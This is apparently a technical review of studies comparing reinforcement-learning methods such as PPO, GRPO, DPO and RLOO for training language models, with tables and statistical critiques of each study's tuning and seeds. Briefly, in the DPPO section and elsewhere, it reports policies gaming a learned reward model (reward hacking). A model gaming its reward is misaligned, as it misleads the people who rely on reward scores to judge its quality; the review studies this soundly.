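| −0.4 to 0.6 | Equivalent |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Equivalent, although A is slightly better |
| −0.9 to 2.1 | Undecided |
| 1.2 to 2.6 | A is better by more than the margin |

The 90% interval for VC-PPO's lead over GRPO is 0.2 to 1.6 points, so we can't yet tell whether the two are equivalent within one point. In a similar case, Fu and colleagues are careful to call VEPO competitive with a rival rather than better. Its lead on one measure was 0.4 points, with a 95% interval of −0.3 to 1.1.

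If the methods are truly equal and the seed standard deviation is 2.2 points, 83 runs per method give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within one point. If the true difference is half a point, the same chance takes about 240 runs per method. An inaccurate judge makes real differences look smaller, so equivalence becomes too easy to claim. With a judge that is right 70% of the time, a margin of five points in the true win rate must be reduced to two points in the measured win rate.

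A sound rule is to set the margin before training and call two methods equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference, calculated from repeated training runs, lies entirely within the margin. If the interval includes both zero and differences larger than the margin, the comparison is inconclusive.

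## What comparisons on learned rewards have found

The best-known comparisons on learned rewards date from 2024, and they seem to contradict one another. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that PPO is the wrong method for RLHF because simpler online methods beat it. Xu, Fu and colleagues found in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that well-tuned PPO beats DPO, and Ivison, Wang and colleagues found a smaller advantage for PPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. In 2025, a much larger study from Google placed PPO in the middle of its ranking. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each team set up PPO and DPO.

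### Simpler online methods against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues used two open models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. They trained Pythia to summarize Reddit posts and trained both models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. For each pairing of model and dataset, all the online methods used the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts with reference answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won.

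| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RAFT, 4 answers per prompt | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO, offline | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

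The vanilla policy gradient keeps PPO's value model but sets $\lambda$ to 1 and removes the probability ratio and the clip. On Llama, RLOO with four answers beat PPO by 32.1 points. Switching from PPO to the vanilla policy gradient accounts for 20.3 of those points, REINFORCE's running average added 3.0, and RLOO's four answers per prompt added 8.8. The paper's headline claim, that basic policy gradients beat PPO by up to 20.3 points, is therefore about a method that still has a value model.

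With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about two points. Replacing the value model with a running average raised the win rate by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points in the three tests, so those gains could be noise. The results are much stronger evidence against these PPO settings than against the value model. Removing the clip hardly changed the reward in a separate test, so most of the harm probably came from setting $\lambda$ below 1.

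PPO's 32.0% win rate on Llama is also suspiciously low, since offline DPO won 61.9% with the same model and data. Answer length may be part of the reason, because language-model judges often favor longer answers. On a test prompt about why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO policy gave a single nine-word sentence. RLOO's answer began with the same sentence and added two more, with an explanation and some advice. But PPO also earned a lower reward on the test prompts, so the judge's preference for longer answers can't be the whole explanation.

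RLOO's lead over PPO wasn't measured at equal compute either. With four answers per prompt, RLOO generates four times as many answers per step as a method that draws one. But Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO and RAFT at equal numbers of samples, and RLOO reached higher reward.

### PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues give an example of how offline DPO can fail. A prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. In the only labeled comparison, the first answer is preferred to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability is zero, so a policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% minimizes the loss. PPO can't learn that policy, even if the reward model wrongly gives the third answer 10 points and the first only 1, because the KL penalty on an answer that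 the reference model never gives is infinite.

Real language models give every answer some probability, which weakens the argument. If the reference model gave the third answer once in a million tries, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective would give it about 1% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 99% of the time with $\beta=0.5$. PPO would probably still take a long time to find that answer, because it can only reinforce answers it has sampled. PPO is therefore protected in such cases partly because its search is limited.

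The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama models for dialogue and a 34-billion-parameter model for programming. PPO did better than offline DPO in tests of safety and programming. Xu and colleagues also tried to improve DPO on SafeRLHF, a dialogue dataset with labels for helpfulness and safety. They recommend first fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers, then repeatedly generating new answers and labelling them with a reward model. They also tried removing pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe, but warn that this discards good data and makes the model less helpful.

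They put similar effort into PPO. Their recommended version uses at least 512 answers per batch, normalizes advantages, and lets the reference model slowly follow the policy. These changes clearly helped on programming problems. The effect on HH-RLHF was small, since the chart of PPO's reward covers only 0.70 to 0.72. The moving reference model also makes the comparison with DPO less direct, because PPO can drift further from the starting model than a method with a fixed reference.

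In a broader comparison, Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, with DPO and with PPO on the same five preference datasets. They then averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks grouped into six categories. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
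| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. Treating the datasets as five independent trials gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.3 points, so PPO's advantage is probably real but small. With a lead this small, run-to-run variation is a concern. A repeat of the PPO setup on UltraFeedback, reported in an appendix, scored 61.7 instead of 62.2, which cuts the lead on that dataset from 1.2 points to 0.7.

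The average also combines gains and losses. PPO was 2.9 points better than DPO at coding and 1.3 better at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where the DPO model scored 67.3 and the PPO model 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by at most 0.7 points.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings of separate qualities such as helpfulness. DPO with UltraFeedback scored higher than PPO with any of the other four datasets used to compare the two algorithms.

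PPO also took much longer to train. One run on UltraFeedback took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, after ten hours of reward-model training, whereas DPO took nine hours. Generating answers used more than 95% of PPO's training time, so removing the value model in that system would have saved less than 5%, although it would also have freed memory.

Ivison and colleagues did not search thoroughly for the best settings for either PPO or DPO. They tuned PPO's KL coefficient and tried larger batches, and they took DPO's settings from earlier work after pilot experiments. Raising PPO's batch size from 64 answers to 512 slightly lowered the average score, which seems to conflict with the advice from Xu and colleagues. But Ivison and colleagues still updated the policy after every 64 answers, so the later updates used answers from an outdated policy. Sampling more answers per prompt and using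 more answers in each update reversed part of the drop in score.

The same study is one of the few to compare PPO with best-of-n sampling. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to choose the best of 16 answers from the starting model solved 67% of the problems. PPO trained with the same reward model solved 58%, so it captured only part of what the reward model could contribute in mathematics. However, best-of-16 had the advantage of using the reward model on the test problems themselves, while PPO had trained on general prompts. When PPO trained on GSM8K's own training questions, its best score rose to 62%. PPO was ahead on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general requests. It won 26.7% of comparisons, and best-of-16 won 22.4%.

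That flexibility is a practical advantage over offline DPO. PPO can train on any prompt whose answers the reward model can score, even if nobody has labelled those answers. This advantage depends on a good reward model, though. With the smaller reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, switching to math prompts made the policy worse at math.

### Why fresh answers help

Online training can correct the kind of failure that Xu and colleagues describe. If the policy starts to favor an answer outside the dataset, it will soon sample that answer, and the reward model can give it a low score.

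Ivison and colleagues describe two other 2024 studies of this question. Tajwar and colleagues found that using fresh samples and making bad answers less likely through updates were both important when the best answers were far from what the starting model usually wrote and the preference data were skewed. Tang and colleagues trained models with IPO, a close relative of DPO, on a static dataset and with several ways of updating or reordering the data during training. Reordering gives the policy the same pairs, so if it changes the result, the range of answers in the dataset can't be the only cause.

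These explanations support online training in general, and PPO is only one way to do it. When an online version of DPO does nearly as well as PPO, most of PPO's lead over offline DPO probably comes from using answers newly generated during training.

### How the 2024 results fit together

The studies disagree on whether PPO beats offline DPO. Ahmadian and colleagues found DPO ahead of PPO on dialogue by 9.8 points with Pythia and 29.9 with Llama, whereas the other two teams found PPO ahead. The finding that RLOO beats PPO is consistent with the finding that PPO beats DPO, because they compare PPO with different algorithms.

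Both findings can be right because the two studies used different versions of PPO, and a well-tuned PPO could beat offline DPO even if a poorly tuned one loses to it. Xu and colleagues improved theirs with large batches and normalized advantages, while the version Ahmadian and colleagues tested lost heavily to a policy gradient method with the same kind of value model.

The versions of DPO also differed. HH-RLHF has no separate demonstrations, so Ahmadian and colleagues fine-tuned their starting models on the preferred answers before preference training, the same step Xu and colleagues recommend for repairing DPO. The summarization data did have separate demonstrations, and there DPO finished one point behind PPO instead of far ahead.

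The successful changes both reduce noise. A larger batch averages more answers into each update, and RLOO uses several answers per prompt both for its baseline and for the update itself. RLOO might therefore still beat a carefully tuned PPO, or its advantage might mostly disappear. Xu and colleagues tested their improved PPO against DPO and two other preference methods, RRHF and PRO, but not against RLOO.

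### Google's comparison at 2 billion parameters

Spangher and colleagues ran the widest search, with more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 TPU-hours. All the policies started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already fine-tuned for the task. The learned-reward tests used Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF, which Ahmadian and colleagues also used. From each algorithm's 27 configurations, the team selected the best runs by reward and by how closely their text overlapped with reference answers. They then used reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to compare the selected policies' answers with the starting model's on 200 prompts.

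| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 53% | 55% | 56% | 59% |
| REINFORCE | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| DPO, online | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 48% | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-n training | 64% | 52% | 68% | 58% |

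When the smaller judge scored the outputs, PPO ranked tenth on summaries and sixth on dialogue. The paper gives win rates for 18 algorithms, though it refers to 16 in one place and 17 in another. REINFORCE with a baseline, GRPO and online DPO did well on both tasks. IPO tied for first place on summaries but lost to the starting model on dialogue when scored by the smaller judge, so a test on summaries alone would have been misleading.

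The largest gap between PPO and another method on summaries was 12 points with the smaller judge. Treating the samples as independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66\times0.34+0.54\times0.46}{200}}\approx 0.049,$$

or 4.9 points. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.014. That would be significant if REINFORCE with a baseline were the only rival. For someone who compares PPO with all 17 other methods, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.003, and the gap misses it. GRPO's 11-point lead and online DPO's 8-point lead are less certain still.

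The dialogue results make it more likely that PPO's policies really were worse. REINFORCE with a baseline beat PPO by 7 points on dialogue and by an average of 9.5 points (standard error 3.4) over the two tasks. Every method answered the same prompts, so the gaps may be more certain than these formulas suggest. PPO's 17-point loss to GRPO on summaries, with the larger judge, is the only one of its losses that passes the 0.003 threshold by itself. But the judge may be biased toward GRPO's style, which could explain part of that gap.

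These calculations account only for the choice of prompts. If training runs of the same method also varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, a plausible but invented figure, the standard error of the 12-point gap would rise to 6.5 points and the p-value to 0.06. The paper reports no repeated seeds for the winning settings. Testing 27 configurations of each of 18 methods on three tasks, one of which used a rule-based reward, accounts for 1,458 runs. That is less than half of the reported total, so the team may have run repeats that would help measure the variation between runs.

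PPO's tuning is a bigger concern, because the search varied the sampling temperature but not the clip range, $\lambda$ or value-model settings. The selected PPO policy for summaries used a temperature of 2, the highest value in the search, and a learning rate ten times that of REINFORCE with a baseline.

A temperature of 2 makes unlikely tokens far more common. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and 10,000 others share the remaining 10% equally. At a temperature of 2, the first token's probability falls to about 3%. Unless the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, the text would be close to nonsense. REINFORCE had the same choice of temperatures and did best at 1 on every task. The temperature grid alone therefore doesn't explain PPO's lower score, but it used up trials that could have gone to tuning $\lambda$ or the value model.

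Spangher and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that PPO did badly because its limits on each update were too strict. The actor-critic method, which uses a learned critic without PPO's clip, scored within two points of PPO in every test, so the problem may have been the critic or its settings. REINFORCE with a baseline also doesn't clearly show the effect of removing the value model, because the paper describes its baseline as "typically the state's expected value", which could itself be a learned prediction.

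Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during training, so their DPO was an online method. Its scores of 62% and 67% don't show how standard offline DPO would have done. Together with the scores for REINFORCE and GRPO, these results suggest that several quite different updates work well on fresh answers.

The runs were also short and the models small. Compute averaged fewer than nine TPU-hours per run, and no people judged the answers. One of the paper's examples of a bad summary is a single repeated word fragment, and the team warns that policies that collapsed this way sometimes earned artificially high rewards. For someone with a 2-billion-parameter model and only a few tuning runs, the study is a good reason to try REINFORCE with a baseline or GRPO before PPO. It doesn't show whether either would beat PPO with a well-trained value model.

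### Replacing PPO's clip

A more recent experiment by Qi and colleagues changed only the limit on updates. They compared GRPO, which keeps PPO's clip, with DPPO, which limits how much probability an update can move. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on UltraFeedback and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on HH-RLHF, using the same 8-billion-parameter reward model for both. DPPO's reward rose faster and ended higher in both tests. The experiment did not include PPO with a value model.

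In a third run, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3 on UltraFeedback. After 150 steps, the policy trained with DPPO had a reward of 51.3 and the one trained with GRPO had 36.7. They then tested both policies on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.4% | 59.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 72.2% | 77.1% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 79.9% | 80.9% | 2,003 |

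DPPO's win rate was 7.7 points higher than GRPO's, but only 3.9 points higher after adjusting for length. About half of the lead may therefore reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers. A 14.6-point difference in reward also corresponded to a fairly small difference in adjusted win rate.

The choice of checkpoint matters because DPPO's reward rises faster than GRPO's, and the best step for one may not be the best for the other. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3 and GRPO's to 45.2. Qi and colleagues used step 150 because later policies did worse on AlpacaEval despite their higher rewards, which they attribute to reward hacking.

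Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping hardly matters in RLHF, but their policies changed slowly between updates, so there was little to clip. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict DPPO's gain. These results support replacing the clip in some RLHF runs, but they don't help in choosing between a value model and a group baseline.

### Who beat whom

The missing experiment would test a well-tuned PPO with a good value model against RLOO, GRPO and online DPO, using the same learned reward and several seeds for each method. In the table, "over" means the first method had the higher reported score.

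| Study | Size and task | Who beat whom | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | 7B; summaries and dialogue | RLOO over REINFORCE over PPO; DPO over PPO on dialogue only | Tested PPO's $\lambda$ and clip; Spangher and colleagues call the overall search "somewhat limited" |
| Xu and colleagues | 7B dialogue; 34B programming | PPO over offline DPO | Improved PPO's batch size, advantage normalization and reference model; also tried repairs to DPO |
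| Ivison and colleagues | 13B; 11 benchmarks | PPO over offline DPO by 0.7 points | Tuned PPO's KL coefficient; took DPO's settings from earlier work |
| Spangher and colleagues | 2B; summaries and dialogue | REINFORCE with baseline, GRPO and online DPO over PPO | 27 configurations per method; none varied PPO's clip, $\lambda$ or value-model settings |
| Qi and colleagues | 4B and 9B; general requests and dialogue | DPPO over GRPO | AlpacaEval comparison at the same step for both; no PPO with a value model |

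## What comparisons on checkable rewards have found

Most of the recent tests of reinforcement learning algorithms for language models use mathematics or code, where a program can check each answer. Checking takes little compute, needs no human labels, and lets another team reproduce the reward exactly. Apart from errors in the checker, a higher score on held-out problems is also a real improvement, whereas a higher score from a learned reward model may only mean that the policy has found answers the model overrates.

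Findings about noisy gradients, outdated answers and mismatches between sampler and trainer should carry over to learned rewards, because these problems cause trouble whatever produces the reward. But reasoning runs usually leave out the KL penalty, so they don't test how well an algorithm balances reward against divergence. Most of their rewards take only two values, so whole groups of answers often tie, which rarely happens with a reward model. Their answers can also run to thousands of tokens, far longer than most chat answers. An algorithm that learns faster from correct scores would also exploit a reward model's mistakes faster.

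### ScaleRL and its curve of performance against compute

Researchers usually compare algorithms after a fixed amount of training, but the leader at that point may not stay ahead. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to predict which algorithms would win with more compute. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.2 million at $3 per hour. For each run, they fitted a curve to the share of held-out problems that the policy solved:

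$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, and $R_C$ is the score after $C$ GPU-hours. $A$ is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. Reaching 90% of the gain takes $9^{1/B}$ times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, or three times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ when $B=2$ and nine times when $B=1$. Khatri and colleagues treat $B$ as a measure of efficiency, but a higher $B$ helps only after the midpoint. At half of $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, a run with $B=2$ has made 20% of its possible gain, compared with 33% for a run with $B=1$.

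In the invented example below, both methods start at 0.30 and have $B=2$. Method X has a ceiling of 0.55 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and method Y has a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 3,000.

| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 8,000 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 16,000 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A team that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose X, although Y is better for anyone who can afford twice as much.

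In most of their runs, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems, using 16 answers to each of 48 prompts per update. They started from an algorithm close to GRPO, with DAPO's higher upper clip limit and no KL penalty. They first changed one part at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then ran the more stable versions for longer.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
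| Compute the model's last layer in 32-bit precision | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Replace DAPO's loss with CISPO's or GSPO's | Much higher ceiling |
| Leave out prompts whose answers all earn the same reward | Higher ceiling |
| Retire prompts that the policy solves at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
| Raise the length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Slower start, higher ceiling |
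| Use larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Generate answers continuously instead of waiting for each batch | Similar ceiling, reached with less compute |
| Normalize advantages by prompt, by batch or not at all | Little difference |
| Vary answers per prompt from 8 to 32 with the same total batch | Little difference |

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions now reached nearly the same ceiling. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly lowered $B$, from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, this would raise the compute needed to reach 90% of the gain by 16%. In the full recipe, the 32-bit layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one.

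The precision fix and CISPO probably solve overlapping problems. The fix reduces false differences between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities, and CISPO makes training less sensitive to the differences that remain. Either one can therefore seem almost useless in a strong recipe even if it seemed essential in a weak one.

### How well small runs predicted large ones

On the 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000. On Llama 4 Scout, a larger model made of specialized subnetworks, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. These are good forecasts, but they extend the compute by a factor of only two or three, so they don't show that a 4,000-hour test can predict a 100,000-hour run. The starting algorithm became unstable after about 3,500 hours, so its early curve couldn't have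 predicted its later performance.

The forecast also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same 50,000 hours and got a ceiling of 1.0, while the actual run leveled off near 0.65. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the ScaleRL curve with a simpler one in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both explained more than 99% of the variation in the fitted data on average, even though the simpler curve has no ceiling. A close fit before the score levels off is therefore weak evidence about the ceiling. Forecasts at up to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning.

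Across three ScaleRL runs, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, and Khatri and colleagues adopted an error margin of 0.02. This margin is too narrow for comparing two single runs, because if ceilings vary with a standard deviation of 0.015, two runs of the same algorithm will differ by more than 0.02 about a third of the time. The 0.09 gain from the precision fix is much larger than this variation, but a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 from a new loss function could be chance.

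To use the ScaleRL method for RLHF, researchers would have to fit a curve that can fall as well as rise, using scores from people or a gold model. The ScaleRL curve can only rise, but the true quality of answers under a learned reward can rise and then fall. A curve fitted to the reward model's score could predict that score accurately while people's opinion of the answers got worse.

ScaleRL's main experiments do not include PPO with a value model. In the paper, "PPO-off-policy" refers to a schedule that samples a large batch and then makes one or more updates from it. The runs with this schedule calculate advantages from groups of answers, as GRPO does. Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL with four published recipes (DeepSeek's GRPO, ByteDance's DAPO, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax-M1), none of which uses a value model.

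One of their results does bear on the two possible benefits of a value model, a better baseline and credit for individual tokens. Averaging over 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 also gives a better baseline, but it made little difference when the total batch size stayed the same. The better baseline may have helped slightly, but using fewer prompts reduced variety and may have canceled the benefit. Still, if a value model improves on ScaleRL, the improvement will more likely come from credit for individual tokens.

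### oxRL and rankings that change with model size

ScaleRL shows that a ranking can change with compute, and Li argues that it can change with model size. The oxRL study, a single-author preprint, compares eight methods in about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models, mostly scored on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table leaves out GSPO and CISPO, and its GRPO row is for a version that works on individual tokens. KTO learns from single answers labeled good or bad, and SimPO is a version of DPO without a reference model.

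| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, any answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | not run | not run | not run |

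Supervised fine-tuning falls from first place at 3 billion parameters to last at 7 billion, while SimPO rises from last to first. But the first three columns count an answer only if it follows an exact format. The last column accepts other formats, and there SimPO ranks fourth of five. Accepting other formats can also introduce errors, for example when the program mistakes a number written after the answer for the answer itself. Because the ranking depends so much on how the program reads answers, it is weak evidence about which algorithm most improves mathematical ability.

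The 3-billion-parameter results show this more clearly. The starting model solved 62.9% of the problems when Li accepted answers in any format. On the same measure, the models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and SimPO scored between 40.6% and 44.3%, a drop of about 20 points. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO made the model follow the required format slightly more often, and SimPO made it do so less often.

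The differences also mostly disappeared on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. With scores near 27%, the standard error for each model is about 0.6 points, so the MATH ranking could easily be noise.

None of this evidence concerns PPO directly. Li's code includes PPO, but it isn't one of the study's eight methods. Li also ran no online method at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether GRPO's lead at 1.5 billion holds in larger models. At that size, GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 3.6 points across three seeds, well beyond the variation between runs, but it used about 12 times as many GPU-hours.

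Li's online results conflict with those of ScaleRL, where Khatri and colleagues found CISPO to be the best loss they tested. In Li's tests, CISPO scored 0.15% at 0.5 billion parameters and 5.2% at 1.5 billion, far below the untrained models. Between 73% and 85% of its token ratios fell outside the clip range, and its KL divergence wasn't a valid number. Something was probably wrong with the implementation or its settings, so this isn't good evidence against CISPO.

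### Twenty versions of DPO and a seed bug

Li also trained models with 1.5 billion parameters using 20 versions of DPO, with five seeds for each version. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO after a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function yields almost no improvement.

The test was too small to support that conclusion. Li claims an 80% chance of detecting differences of one point, but ordinary DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. By the formula from the section on sample sizes, five runs per method can reliably detect a difference of about

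$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{15.7\times 2.27^2}{5}}\approx 4.0\text{ points},$$

or about 5.5 points after the correction. Detecting one point would take about 81 runs per method even without the correction. ORPO, which combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning, beat DPO by 4.1 points, with an uncorrected 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7. It missed the corrected threshold, but that is no reason to think its true advantage is close to zero.

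Li also didn't tune the settings for each variant, which may be why SimPO damaged the smaller models. SimPO's loss pushes a pair of answers apart until $\beta$ times the difference in their average log-probability per token exceeds a margin $\gamma$. With Li's values of $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the difference must reach 5 nats per token, so a typical token in the preferred answer would have to be about 150 times as likely as one in the rejected answer. The loss therefore keeps pushing at nearly full strength however well the policy separates the two answers.

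The seed bug made the original scores look far more certain than they were. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% on all three original seeds because every run saw the same data in the same order. After Li fixed the bug, three new DPO runs scored between 48.2% and 49.6%, and SimPO fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. The ranking of the offline methods at this size stayed the same.

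Li repeated only some of the 3-billion-parameter runs, and two DPO runs there with different seeds scored 4 points apart. Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at that size could be due to chance. In the study of DPO variants, 12 of the 20 versions ended with identical training losses for all five seeds, yet every version's accuracy varied. It's unclear where that variation came from, so the four-point estimate of the smallest difference the study could detect is only approximate.

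### PPO with a value model against GRPO

A smaller study that did include PPO, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and tested it on four general reasoning benchmarks. All three algorithms improved on the starting model. DAPO did best overall, but only without the step that replaces prompts whose answers all earn the same reward, which added more than 25% to the training time without raising accuracy. The training curves appear to come from single runs, so the study is more useful for choosing settings to try than for ranking the algorithms.

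The generative-critic study by Shan and colleagues is more informative because it repeats its two main baselines. Over three seeds, GRPO averaged 49.96 and VC-PPO averaged 50.85. The earlier t-interval for this gap narrowly included zero. With standard deviations between seeds of 0.400 and 0.426, the corresponding test statistic is

$$t=\frac{50.85-49.96}{\sqrt{0.400^2/3+0.426^2/3}}\approx 2.64.$$

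The usual 5% threshold is 2.78, so the gap is not quite significant, with a p-value of about 0.058. The original pair of runs differed by only 0.17 points, so most of the evidence for VC-PPO comes from the repeats. But VC-PPO scored higher than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, so a small advantage is more likely than none.

VC-PPO used more compute to get this advantage. Both methods trained on the same number of answers, but Shan and colleagues estimate that VC-PPO needed 2.1 times as many calculations as GRPO in total, including value pretraining. The difference in GPU-hours could be smaller, because generating answers is slow relative to the number of calculations it takes. GRPO might close the 0.9-point gap if it used the same amount of compute as VC-PPO by training more.

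The policy trained with the generative critic scored 51.90 in its only run, using about 4.5 times the computation of GRPO. Almost all of its 1.05-point average lead over VC-PPO came from two small benchmarks, AIME 2024 (3.8 points) and AMC 2023 (3.2 points). It led by only 0.3 points on OlympiadBench and was slightly behind on the other three. The critic's squared error was 20% lower than an ordinary value model's on problems like those in its training data, and 52% lower on the less familiar problems of AIME 2024. The critic may therefore keep working as the policy changes.

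Other recent work also suggests that the quality of the value model matters more than whether there is one. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compares plain PPO, GRPO and SP³O (PPO with a repaired value model) on seven math benchmarks. The table lists the paper's averages next to those of Shan and colleagues, but scores can only be compared within the same study.

| Study and version of PPO | Model size | PPO | GRPO | PPO's lead |
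|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, plain PPO | 4B | 37.6 | 39.3 | −1.7 |
| *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, SP³O | 4B | 45.6 | 39.3 | 6.3 |
| *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, plain PPO | 8B | 48.5 | 47.9 | 0.6 |
| *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, SP³O | 8B | 50.5 | 47.9 | 2.6 |
| Shan and colleagues, VC-PPO | 8B | 50.9 | 50.0 | 0.9 |
| Shan and colleagues, generative critic (one run) | 8B | 51.9 | 50.0 | 1.9 |

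*Privy to the Foil* (2026) similarly reports that a value model with access to extra information beat both PPO and critic-free methods at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each of these papers introduces the value model that won its comparison, so the model's developers had more reason to tune it than the baselines.

### When a value model is worth its cost

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the results are mixed because a value model makes the gradient less noisy but can also point it in slightly the wrong direction. A larger batch reduces noise but can't correct the direction, so PPO should do better with small batches and GRPO with large ones.

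They measure the direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when an estimated gradient points the same way as the true one and 0 when it is at right angles. Let $c$ be the similarity of a method's average gradient to the true gradient, and $\nu$ its noise relative to the size of that average. With $B$ answers in the batch (this $B$ is unrelated to ScaleRL's), the expected similarity of one update is about

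$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Suppose PPO has $c=0.80$ and $\nu=500$, and GRPO has $c=0.95$ and $\nu=2{,}000$. With a batch of 500 answers, PPO's update has a similarity of 0.57 and GRPO's has 0.42. With 16,000 answers, PPO's has 0.79 and GRPO's has 0.90. The two are equal at about 3,200 answers. If PPO relied less on the value model's predictions and had $c=0.93$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, GRPO would need about 22,000 answers to match it.

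Wei and colleagues tested this with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. PPO and GRPO both limited updates by ignoring tokens with probability ratios outside 0.5 to 5, so the experiments compare only how they calculate advantages and don't test PPO's clip. PPO used a $\lambda$ that depends on answer length, as in *VAPO*. For the first token of a long answer, the three settings tested put a weight of almost zero, 14% or 51% on the actual outcome and the rest on the value model's later predictions.

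| Task and model | Answers per update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 3B | 4 and 16 | Best version of PPO ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points |
| Mathematics, 3B | 1,024 and 4,096 | GRPO level with or ahead of every version of PPO |
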